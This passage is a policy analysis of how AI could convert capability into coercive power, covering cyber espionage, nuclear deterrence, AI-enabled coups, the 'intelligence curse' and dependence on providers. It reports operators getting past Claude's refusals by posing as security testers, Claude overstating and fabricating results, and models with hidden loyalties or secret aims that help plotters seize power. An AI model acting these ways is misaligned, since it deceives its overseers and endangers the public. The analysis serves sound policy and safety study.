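A large lead can even weaken the assurance that compliance will bring relief. Patell and Guest give two reasons other states might distrust American promises of restraint. The United States might make a promise while rivals can still punish it for breaking its word, then become too strong to punish. Its leaders might also change, or want more once they can get it. Both possibilities raise q, so a weaker state may resist because it expects to suffer either way. Patell and Guest suggest actions that would make a later attack difficult or impossible, but they concede that a believable commitment is hard to make if everyone is sure that the United States alone will have such power, and easier if rivals doubt it.

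### Cyber operations

The best-documented real attack by a frontier model was a theft, which Schelling would have classed as brute force. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it attributed to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

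Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. They also depended on a model controlled by Anthropic, which banned their accounts as it identified them. The campaign is good evidence that AI reduces the labour needed to break into networks, but it provides little evidence about whether victims would make concessions, because the group demanded nothing from them.

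Models have since become much better at carrying out cyberattacks without supervision. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises figures that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company. By early 2026 they could complete more than half of it. The best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months before, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. Models did badly at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once, and defenders could detect their activity fairly easily.

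Parts of that assessment were soon out of date. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had completed the 32-step simulation "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of expert-level tasks on specific skills. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. A later version of the model completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts.

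A holder that can afford more compute can also get further in a cyberattack with the same model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used on each attempt, so each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same number of steps. AISI saw no sign of a limit.

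Woodward and Rogoyski add that real AI campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, and that AI does not yet create access where security is sound. An incident they discuss casts some doubt on this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed it was running them in an isolated test environment. On the way, the models obtained login details and found a previously unknown flaw, which routine updates could not have fixed.

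Such flaws are especially valuable to attackers, and Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected defenders. These included eleven launch partners, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

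In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in the power, water and healthcare sectors. In October it moved the members into a larger programme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

An attacker cannot use a flaw to coerce anyone who has already repaired it, so searching for flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that defenders now find flaws faster than they can check, disclose and repair them. An attacker with a similar model has the most time to act against organisations that repair slowly. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Some rivals had them sooner, and by September anyone could download an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind.

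Even a successful break-in may not produce a concession. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientists Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan concluded that cyber operations are a weak tool of coercion when a state uses them alone. An attacker may need to prove that it has access to a power grid to be believed, but the proof helps the operator find and close the gap. If the attacker hides its identity, the target may not know whose demand to meet. The damage is also often temporary, which makes h small compared with the interests governments fight over.

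AI weakens the objection about proof. An attacker who knows of only one flaw loses the use of it by revealing it, but an attacker whose model keeps finding new flaws can reveal some and still have others. Criminals already coerce companies and hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files. The victim can see the harm, knows the price and usually has some reason to expect that paying will produce a working key. But these demands are tiny compared with those that states make of one another. A hospital may pay to get its records back, but a government is unlikely to give up territory to restore its email. So far, AI has had much less effect on what governments would concede to stop an attack than on what attackers can break.

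### Weapons, surveillance and planning

Weapons can do more lasting harm than most cyberattacks, but someone has to build and test them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. Much of the cost of aerospace products goes to engineers, lawyers and paperwork. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending and administration for another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, technicians and some engineering.

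By themselves, these figures support a large saving, but not a tenfold one. If AI reduced the first two categories to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require direct costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale replies that component prices also include a lot of intellectual labour. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. That saving is plausible for parts that companies make in small numbers, but less so for fuel, metal or a test flight.

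Surveillance makes the other instruments more effective, though it rarely hurts anyone directly. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026, and AI can search them much faster. Surveillance also affects p and q. A coercer who can see who has complied is more likely to punish those who refuse and less likely to punish those who obey by mistake. If a monitoring system wrongly flags 5% of the people who obey, and punishment follows automatically, q is at least 0.05 for everyone. Surveillance with many errors can thus leave people with less reason to obey than a slower, accurate system.

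In planning, AI can compare many options and coordinate operations that would otherwise need a large staff. The 2025 espionage campaign is a small example, in which a few people directed simultaneous attacks on many targets. But a planner must also predict how frightened or angry people will respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the concern that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

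Faster plans also leave less time for diplomacy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, as writing that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. An ultimatum is no use to a coercer if it expires before the other government can agree to it.

### Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

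Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for AI as a means of coercion, because a state with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can do terrible harm to a much stronger enemy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would overcome this deterrent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his prediction that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Aschenbrenner expected better sensors and targeting, and robot factories that could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

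According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks when Aschenbrenner wrote. He was right to expect rapid progress in work that models can do on a computer. Nobody has publicly demonstrated comparable progress in finding submarines or shooting down missiles.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) states that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear-armed rival's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. The attacker would have to find and disable nearly all of the rival's forces and stop whatever survived, all before the rival could respond.

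#### Finding and disabling hidden forces

Submarines are the hardest forces to find, because seawater blocks radar and the oceans are vast and noisy. China and Russia also move missiles around on trucks. Pimpale expects that a state with a large AI lead could afford dense networks of satellites to detect the traces submarines leave at the surface, and underwater drones to follow the submarines. The same satellites could locate the trucks. AI might combine many weak signals that human analysts would miss.

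The strongest objection is that nearly complete success is not enough. If an attacker destroys each target independently with probability r, its chance of destroying all n is rⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

In practice, failures are correlated, because one mistake about how a submarine sounds could hide a whole fleet and one breakthrough could expose it. Still, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so a single survivor could make the attack disastrous for the attacker. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation against the real targets. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview, doubts that a president would accept without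 question an AI system's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons are. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, accepts that a large technological lead could make such an attack possible, but argues that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only AI processing of passive sonar data improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. This contradicts Pimpale's hopes for satellites, at least for known methods. Pimpale's best reply is that AI could compress decades of research into years. But faster research would not remove the physical limits on seeing through seawater, and the side hiding its submarines can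 also make progress.

An attacker might instead disable the command networks that carry the order to retaliate. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that conventional technologies could paralyse or limit a second strike, which once required nuclear weapons. They add that this may tempt states to strike first in a crisis. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to matter here, though mainly to gain time for other attacks.

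Nuclear command systems have considerable defences. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone. An attacker that disables the government could therefore trigger the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

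#### Stopping what survives

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy all of its opponent's missiles. Pimpale describes the obstacle as one of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the competition. In his example, AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, which makes defence cheaper. But that is a hundredfold fall, and he forecasts only a tenfold fall for military hardware in general. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal, and the retaliating side could add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors.

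Accuracy matters as much as cost. If one surviving submarine launched 200 warheads and the defence stopped each with probability 0.99, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them would be only 13%. Present systems are far less accurate than this. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could improve tracking and help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals would disguise their tests to mislead it. They could also avoid missile defences altogether, as Russia intends to with a nuclear-powered torpedo.

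#### Acting before rivals react

If rivals have time, they can undo much of an attacker's progress. Many of their options, such as covering roads with netting, building decoy trucks or driving the real ones faster, do not require advanced AI. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, it could never have destroyed them all at once, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted.

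*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) replies that strategic forces take a very long time to change. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031 and intends to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI revealed a fundamental weakness in such submarines, their owner could not quickly replace them. But the attacker would also have to build a great deal. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its own radar network until 2028, and rivals can watch thousands of satellites and interceptors go into orbit. A cyberattack on command networks needs no such visible preparation, so a sudden AI lead would help most with that kind of attack.

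Rivals might also attack the AI project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They expect other states to prevent such a monopoly by sabotage. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each state refrains from seeking sole control because the others could disable its project, at first through covert cyberattacks on training and ultimately by bombing data centres.

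Pimpale points out that sabotage works only before the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems, and that attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. A rival would therefore have to recognise a dangerous project in time, which is difficult when companies keep their best models private. It might also attack without good reason. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. They also report wide disagreement about how likely a preventive attack is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end.

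Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a different response for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They propose that the country make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter opponents' AI-equipped forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If a country can survive a period in which its rival is ahead, it has less reason to sabotage the rival's data centres.

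On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case about a disarming strike, because every part of the attack has to work and the attacker can test almost none of it. Their case is weakest if AI research becomes so fast that the defender has no time to respond. Lalwani accepts that such a sudden acceleration could change the calculation.

A failed or unfinished attempt could still be dangerous. If governments merely suspect that their deterrents will stop working, Pimpale expects them to build more weapons and rely more on launching before incoming missiles land. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also raises the possibility that the leading state could weaken its rival gradually, without taking any single step that would justify nuclear war. Deterrence works best when it protects interests as important as national survival. In Winter-Levy's view, the outcome of a dispute between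 nuclear powers depends less on which is stronger than on which cares more and will accept more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but that has not allowed the United States to dictate Russian policy on interests this important.

### How quickly capability becomes power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against equating capability with power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that better AI methods produce it only after people have built useful applications and reorganised their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, an army with a highly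 capable model would still be limited by its existing weapons, training and chain of command.

The argument fits weapons production well but cyber operations less well, because an attacker can use a new model without reorganising an industry. Partners in Project Glasswing were using Mythos Preview on a large scale within weeks. The patching backlog is the kind of institutional delay that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it helps the attacker. Their essay appeared in April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Later progress does not refute their claim about adoption, but slow institutions now face much more capable attackers than they did then.

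The holder of a decisive AI capability can coerce other countries without being able to defeat a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state subdue others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many of them run old software in their power stations and hospitals. An ally's nuclear guarantee offers them little protection from a cyberattack that shuts off the electricity for a week, since few allies would risk nuclear war over it.

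## Ruling with less human cooperation

Rulers need soldiers to carry out their threats, officials to run the state, workers to produce goods and taxpayers to pay for it all. Any of these people can refuse. If AI systems take over enough of their work, a ruler could lose the support of most of the population and still govern.

### Why rulers depend on other people

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Its members come from the selectorate, the larger group of everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition may number millions of voters in a democracy but only a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

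The larger the winning coalition, the more a leader gains from policies that work for everyone. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to keep supporters content, and can either hand out the money or fund a health service worth $1,000 a year to each person in the country. If the coalition has W members, the health service is the better choice when

$1 billion / W < $1,000, or W > 1 million

A leader with $1 billion to spend who needs two million supporters can give each of them only $500 in cash, so funding the health service is a better way to keep their support. A leader who needs only 5,000 supporters can give each of them $200,000 and has little reason to fund the health service.

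If AI systems took over the work of nearly all the 5,000, only five people's support would still matter. At the same $200,000 each, the five would cost the ruler $1 million, leaving $999 million for other things. Secrets would also be easier to keep. If each person who has to know about an illegal plan has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 95% with five people, 37% with 100 and practically zero with 5,000.

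But each of the five might ask for much more than $200,000. If any one of them could shut the system down, the five together might claim most of the billion. A ruler therefore gains most when the remaining supporters are few and easy to replace.

Leaders also have a motive to shrink the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson argue that good policy is good politics mostly in democracies, where leaders find it harder to stay in office than nondemocratic leaders do.

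Soldiers also care about what other soldiers will do. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. It concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on beliefs about them. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with two more familiar ideas, that the side with more weapons wins or that the side with more public support does. Singh argues that plotters succeed by convincing the armed forces that they have already won, which is why they so often seize the main radio station.

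Singh's theory helps explain why the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the top commanders supported it. It explains Turkey's 2016 coup attempt less well, because soldiers took over the state broadcaster and still lost. Singh uses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana to show the value of controlling information, but the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that it collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. Loyalty also matters, and may determine who gets to broadcast.

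Automated units would not wait to see what others did. In a hypothetical army of 100 battalions, ten will join a coup once 10 others have joined, ten more once 20 have, and so on up to 90, while the last ten will never join. Nobody moves first, so there is no coup. If the plotters replace the last ten with machines that obey the plotters, the first ten human battalions join the machines, then the next ten join, and so on until the whole army has joined, although only a tenth of it is automated. If the machines obeyed parliament instead, the coup would never start. No one knows the real thresholds of any army, but partial automation could matter a great deal.

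### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report describes how AI could help one person or a small group take over a state, including an established democracy. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be.

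The report starts from the premise that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. It assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks, and will control robots that can replace soldiers and labourers. It cites researchers and industry leaders who thought this plausible within five to ten years. The report estimates that by 2030, if AI is as efficient as the human brain, an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system. Because the copies never rest, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The report also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

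Two further premises connect this capability to political power. Competition will push armies, governments and AI companies to replace people with such systems, and whoever shapes the systems can decide whom they obey. Developers can train a machine to be loyal, without having to earn and keep its loyalty as a commander must with a soldier. Forethought derives three risk factors from these premises.

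| Risk factor | What happens | What its user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | AI staff openly put one person's orders above the law or other authorities | An office or senior role that gives the person a claim to their obedience |
| Hidden loyalty | A system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else | Influence over how the system is made; no public office |
| Exclusive access | A few people can use capabilities that nobody else has | Control of the system; an office is one way to get it |

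A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask that military machines obey presidential orders. A company executive has no such reason, and would need a hidden loyalty or exclusive access to control an army. The executive could, however, demand open loyalty from the AI systems that do the company's own work.

It also matters whether a machine obeys an office or a person. A system that obeys whoever is president will obey the winner of the next election, but one that obeys a named individual may keep doing so after that individual loses. Power of the second kind is attached to the person, as charismatic authority is, but machines cannot become disillusioned as human followers can.

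Hidden loyalties depend most on future technology. Researchers have built models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought describes the deception in existing systems as basic and easy to detect. It expects detection to become harder if a leading developer's tools are much better than its auditors', or if auditors cannot examine how the developer trained the model. The risk factors can also reinforce each other. Systems openly loyal to a company's chief could help build hidden loyalties into later systems, and people with exclusive access to the best models could keep others from noticing.

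Forethought describes four ways someone could use military AI to take power. A leader could give orders through a chain of command that gives one person too much authority, an outsider could exploit hidden loyalties in the AI, an attacker could hack the machines, or someone could quickly and secretly build a new force. Only the last would work if the army had not already automated. It also falls outside Singh's definition of a coup, quoted in Anderson (2016), *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, which requires some part of the state's own military, police or security forces to be involved. Singh's findings about soldiers' expectations therefore barely apply to a company with its own drones. Such a company would first need the factories and materials to make the drones, which a government might notice.

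An elected leader could also use AI to remove checks on executive power gradually. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences while leaving supporters alone, or replace officials who might refuse an improper order, including those who run elections. This would require much less new technology than an automated army, since most of it is desk work.

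### How far automation has gone

Armies and ministries adopt new technology slowly, and every route except building a new force depends on some institution using AI. Forethought replies that military competition creates pressure to hurry, that wars and emergencies weaken scrutiny, and that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they kept the rest of the army from intervening. This reply is more convincing for software than for military machines, because a ministry can start using a new model in weeks, but an army needs years to buy and test machines.

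By late 2026 automation had gone furthest in work that people do on computers. In the espionage campaign Anthropic detected in 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work under human direction. The US Department of War and civilian agencies had also used Claude. But no state had replaced its army, police force or civil service with machines. Forethought wrote in 2025 that military AI systems only followed instructions and that their human operators were responsible for keeping them within the law. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War was partly about whether the military could use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

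The share of work that machines do is a poor measure of how many people can still block a decision. An agency might automate 90% of its tasks and still need ten officials to sign each decision. A government that automates only the office that certifies election results has replaced very little labour but may have removed an important veto.

Machines also need people to supply and repair them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to take over office work before robots can do most physical work. An automated army would therefore depend for some time on people who maintain vehicles, run power stations and deliver spare parts.

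These workers' power depends on how quickly their refusal takes effect. Singh counts a coup as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different. Electricity workers could stop a data centre within a week. Mechanics might need months to stop a fleet of drones, and by then the new rulers could have replaced the mechanics or forced them back to work. Refusal by maintenance staff therefore threatens a regime trying to stay in power more than one still seizing it.

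### Rival systems and machines that refuse

Governments could use AI systems from different developers to check one another. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier's machines would be enough for a coup. Suppose a government has three suppliers, each has a 5% chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty, and a coup needs the systems of two. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least two suppliers are compromised is 0.7%, and the chance that two are loyal to the same person is even lower. But if all three use the same underlying model, one hidden loyalty could spread to all of them, bringing the risk back to 5%.

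The leading American developers are close enough in ability for such checks to be possible today. Forethought's argument is strongest if AI-driven research puts one project far ahead and nobody else can judge its work. Forethought therefore warns against merging frontier AI development into a single government project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Competition between companies also offers little protection against a chief executive with private access to unreleased models.

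Another possible check is to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious soldier would. Such a system could be more reliable than a human army in one respect, since nobody could bribe or frighten its copies one by one. But the copies would also share weaknesses, so a false legal argument that persuades one may persuade them all, whereas a human army would probably include some people who saw through it.

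It is also hard to say what obeying the law requires when a president and a supreme court each claim to be acting lawfully. Forethought considers several answers and finds a danger in each. If machines followed the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, those people would have too much power. A committee with the final say on what the rules meant could use the machines to stage its own coup. If the machines relied on their own reading of the text, someone could exploit a loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to test the machines on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone depends on them. It also proposes rules against acts that may be legal but could help prepare for a coup, such as giving a model hidden loyalties.

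Existing models can refuse their users, but not reliably. Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the operators of the espionage campaign got its help by claiming to be security testers. A model that judges each request separately can miss the plan that connects them, so Forethought recommends that people also review records of how a system has been used over many sessions.

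Someone must also be able to keep these safeguards in place. A developer can make a version of its model without them, and a ruler with enough control over the developer can order it to do so. Forethought hopes that contracts between governments and AI companies will help, because neither side can change the terms alone. In the 2026 dispute, however, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on military use. Without such means, a contract restrains a ruler only as long as the ruler obeys the courts.

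### States that no longer need their citizens' work

A government could also stop serving its citizens without anyone seizing power. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can affect who stays in power. If AI replaced most human labour, states and companies would depend much less on people for taxes and profits. Drago and Laine call the result the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals neglect their people.

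If a school place costs the state $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000, a 30% tax on the extra earnings brings in $15,000, which more than covers the cost. If AI does most jobs, the same education might raise earnings by only $10,000 and tax revenue by $3,000. The state would then lose $7,000 on each place and would need a different reason to provide it.

Within companies, Drago and Laine expect automation to begin with a hiring freeze for junior jobs and then move up through management. As it does, fewer employees would be able to hurt the company by resigning. They acknowledge that regulation, unions, high costs and doubtful managers could slow this, and that senior jobs which depend on personal relationships may be harder to automate.

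A large shift in where a government gets its money would be one sign that its country was heading towards the curse. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Drago and Laine compare this with oil's share of state revenue, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

#### What happened in countries with oil

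If the analogy holds, governments funded by oil should be less accountable to their people. Some research supports this. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) found that a large oil or gas discovery cuts an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30% to 50% and more than doubles his remaining time in office. Paldam and Saadaoui (2025), in *Oil countries what kind of capitalism?*, examined 18 OPEC countries that were poor when oil was found. Wealth normally leads to democracy, but in these countries it strengthened existing authoritarian rule.

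These findings fit more than one explanation. In Brausmann and Grieg's model, the ruler and the opposition both spend money on weapons, and a discovery delays the opposition's attack. An autocrat may therefore last longer because oil pays for soldiers, whether or not he has stopped caring about taxpayers.

Other researchers doubt that oil has much effect on democracy. Researchers who compare countries can mistake older differences, such as a history of weak parliaments, for a result of oil wealth. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed changes within each country. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and either the undermining of democracy or less complete transitions to it.

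*Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) identifies a different problem with the evidence linking oil to autocracy. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates are all durable autocracies rich in oil or gas. But they probably exist as separate countries only because Britain, which wanted secure supplies of cheap oil, stopped Saudi Arabia from absorbing them. Counting them separately makes the link between oil and autocracy look stronger than it is. When the paper corrects for this, the estimated effect of oil on autocratic survival is negligible. The correction depends on a judgement about what would have happened without Britain, but there is considerable historical evidence for that judgement.

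The theory may also predict less than Drago and Laine fear. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, point out that the theory implies resource wealth should make autocracies less likely to become democratic, but not that it should make democracies collapse. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception, but warn that few countries have institutions as good.

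#### When rulers share the money

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oil-rich rulers spend generously on the public when an organised mass movement is trying to replace the central government, because welfare can win over the movement's supporters. In oil-rich countries that faced such a threat, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the following 15 years than in those that did not. Eibl and Hertog do not expect separatist movements to have the same effect, since better schools rarely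 satisfy people who want their own state.

This gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI. A population can receive good public services even when its labour contributes little to the state's income, and a very rich state can easily afford them. But in Eibl and Hertog's account, rulers fund these services because they fear being overthrown. If AI replaced soldiers and police as well as workers, a ruler might lose both that fear and the need for taxes. That would leave citizens in a worse position than in any oil state so far, because those states have always needed people to guard their rulers.

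Drago and Laine give two other reasons why AI could have stronger effects than oil. Oil eventually runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and people still have to manage the industry and the state around it. AI could keep improving and take over that management. But AI companies might run short of buyers if workers everywhere lost their incomes, whereas oil states can sell to customers abroad. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and wealthy owners could trade land, energy, computing power and machines among themselves. Such an economy is possible, but nobody has observed one, and voters in a democracy would have years to tax or regulate the companies before it was complete.

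### Losing influence without a plan

In Drago and Laine's argument, some powerful people still benefit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody wants this to happen. Companies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, voters, soldiers and audiences. A company that replaces its staff may beat one that doesn't, and a ministry that lets AI draft its policies may work faster than its rivals abroad. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, but together these steps leave people with fewer ways to change the direction of society.

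Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or an openly hostile AI system, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. On this view, replacing a bad ruler with a good one would help less than it usually does. A well-meaning president who refused to automate might lose a war or an election to someone who did, and one who agreed to automate might have little left to decide.

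*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, and can strike for as long as some of their work matters, so a long decline gives them many chances to interfere. They are less likely to succeed if only a few professions are affected each year and everyone else is content with cheaper services. People have a real incentive to resist, but the argument cannot show how strong their resistance will be.

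### A ruler who depends on machines

A ruler who replaces people with AI also depends on whoever can stop, change or corrupt the AI. In Emerson's terms, this dependence gives them power over the ruler. Few of the 5,000 soldiers and officials in the earlier example could bring down the government alone by refusing to cooperate, but a developer that supplies the model for the whole army might be able to.

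Relying on one system also makes errors harder to notice. Forethought imagines an army whose officers nearly all use the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser and use it to tell every officer at once that the whole military supports the coup. In Singh's terms, this would be much more effective than seizing a radio station, because each officer would receive the message as private advice from a trusted source. The same weakness would threaten the plotters once they were in power. Forethought also warns that AI systems with secret aims of their own might help a coup succeed and later take power from its leaders.

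A ruler can reduce this dependence by keeping copies of several models, owning the chips and having experts examine the systems for faults. Each measure requires skilled people the ruler has to trust. If only five such people remain, the ruler has fewer potential rebels to worry about but is less likely to find out that the systems have stopped following orders.

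## Leverage over those who depend on a provider

A bank or hospital that has built its work around a model depends on the provider much as an automated army would, though less is at stake. The provider's leverage depends on what the customer would lose without the service and what the provider would lose by withdrawing it.

### Emerson's theory of dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome. A and B can be people or groups. This power equals B's dependence on A, and the same holds in the other direction:

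P_ab = D_ba and P_ba = D_ab

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can help it get, and falls with how available that is elsewhere. An alternative reduces dependence less if it is slow or expensive to adopt. For example, a rival model that takes half a year to install reduces a customer's dependence less than one it can use tomorrow. Emerson left the exact form of this relationship to later research.

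A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A (P_ab − P_ba), which is negative if A needs B more than B needs A. When the advantage is zero, neither side dominates, but each may still have a great deal of power over the other, as when a developer and a cloud company could ruin each other. Emerson treated power as a potential that becomes visible only when A demands that B do something B does not want to do.

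Emerson gave the example of two children who have equal power because each is the other's only playmate. A third child then moves in and befriends just one of them. The child with the new friend now needs the old one less and gradually starts to get its way, although neither of the original two may understand why. A provider that signs a large new customer likewise gains power over its existing customers, even if its model and contracts stay the same.

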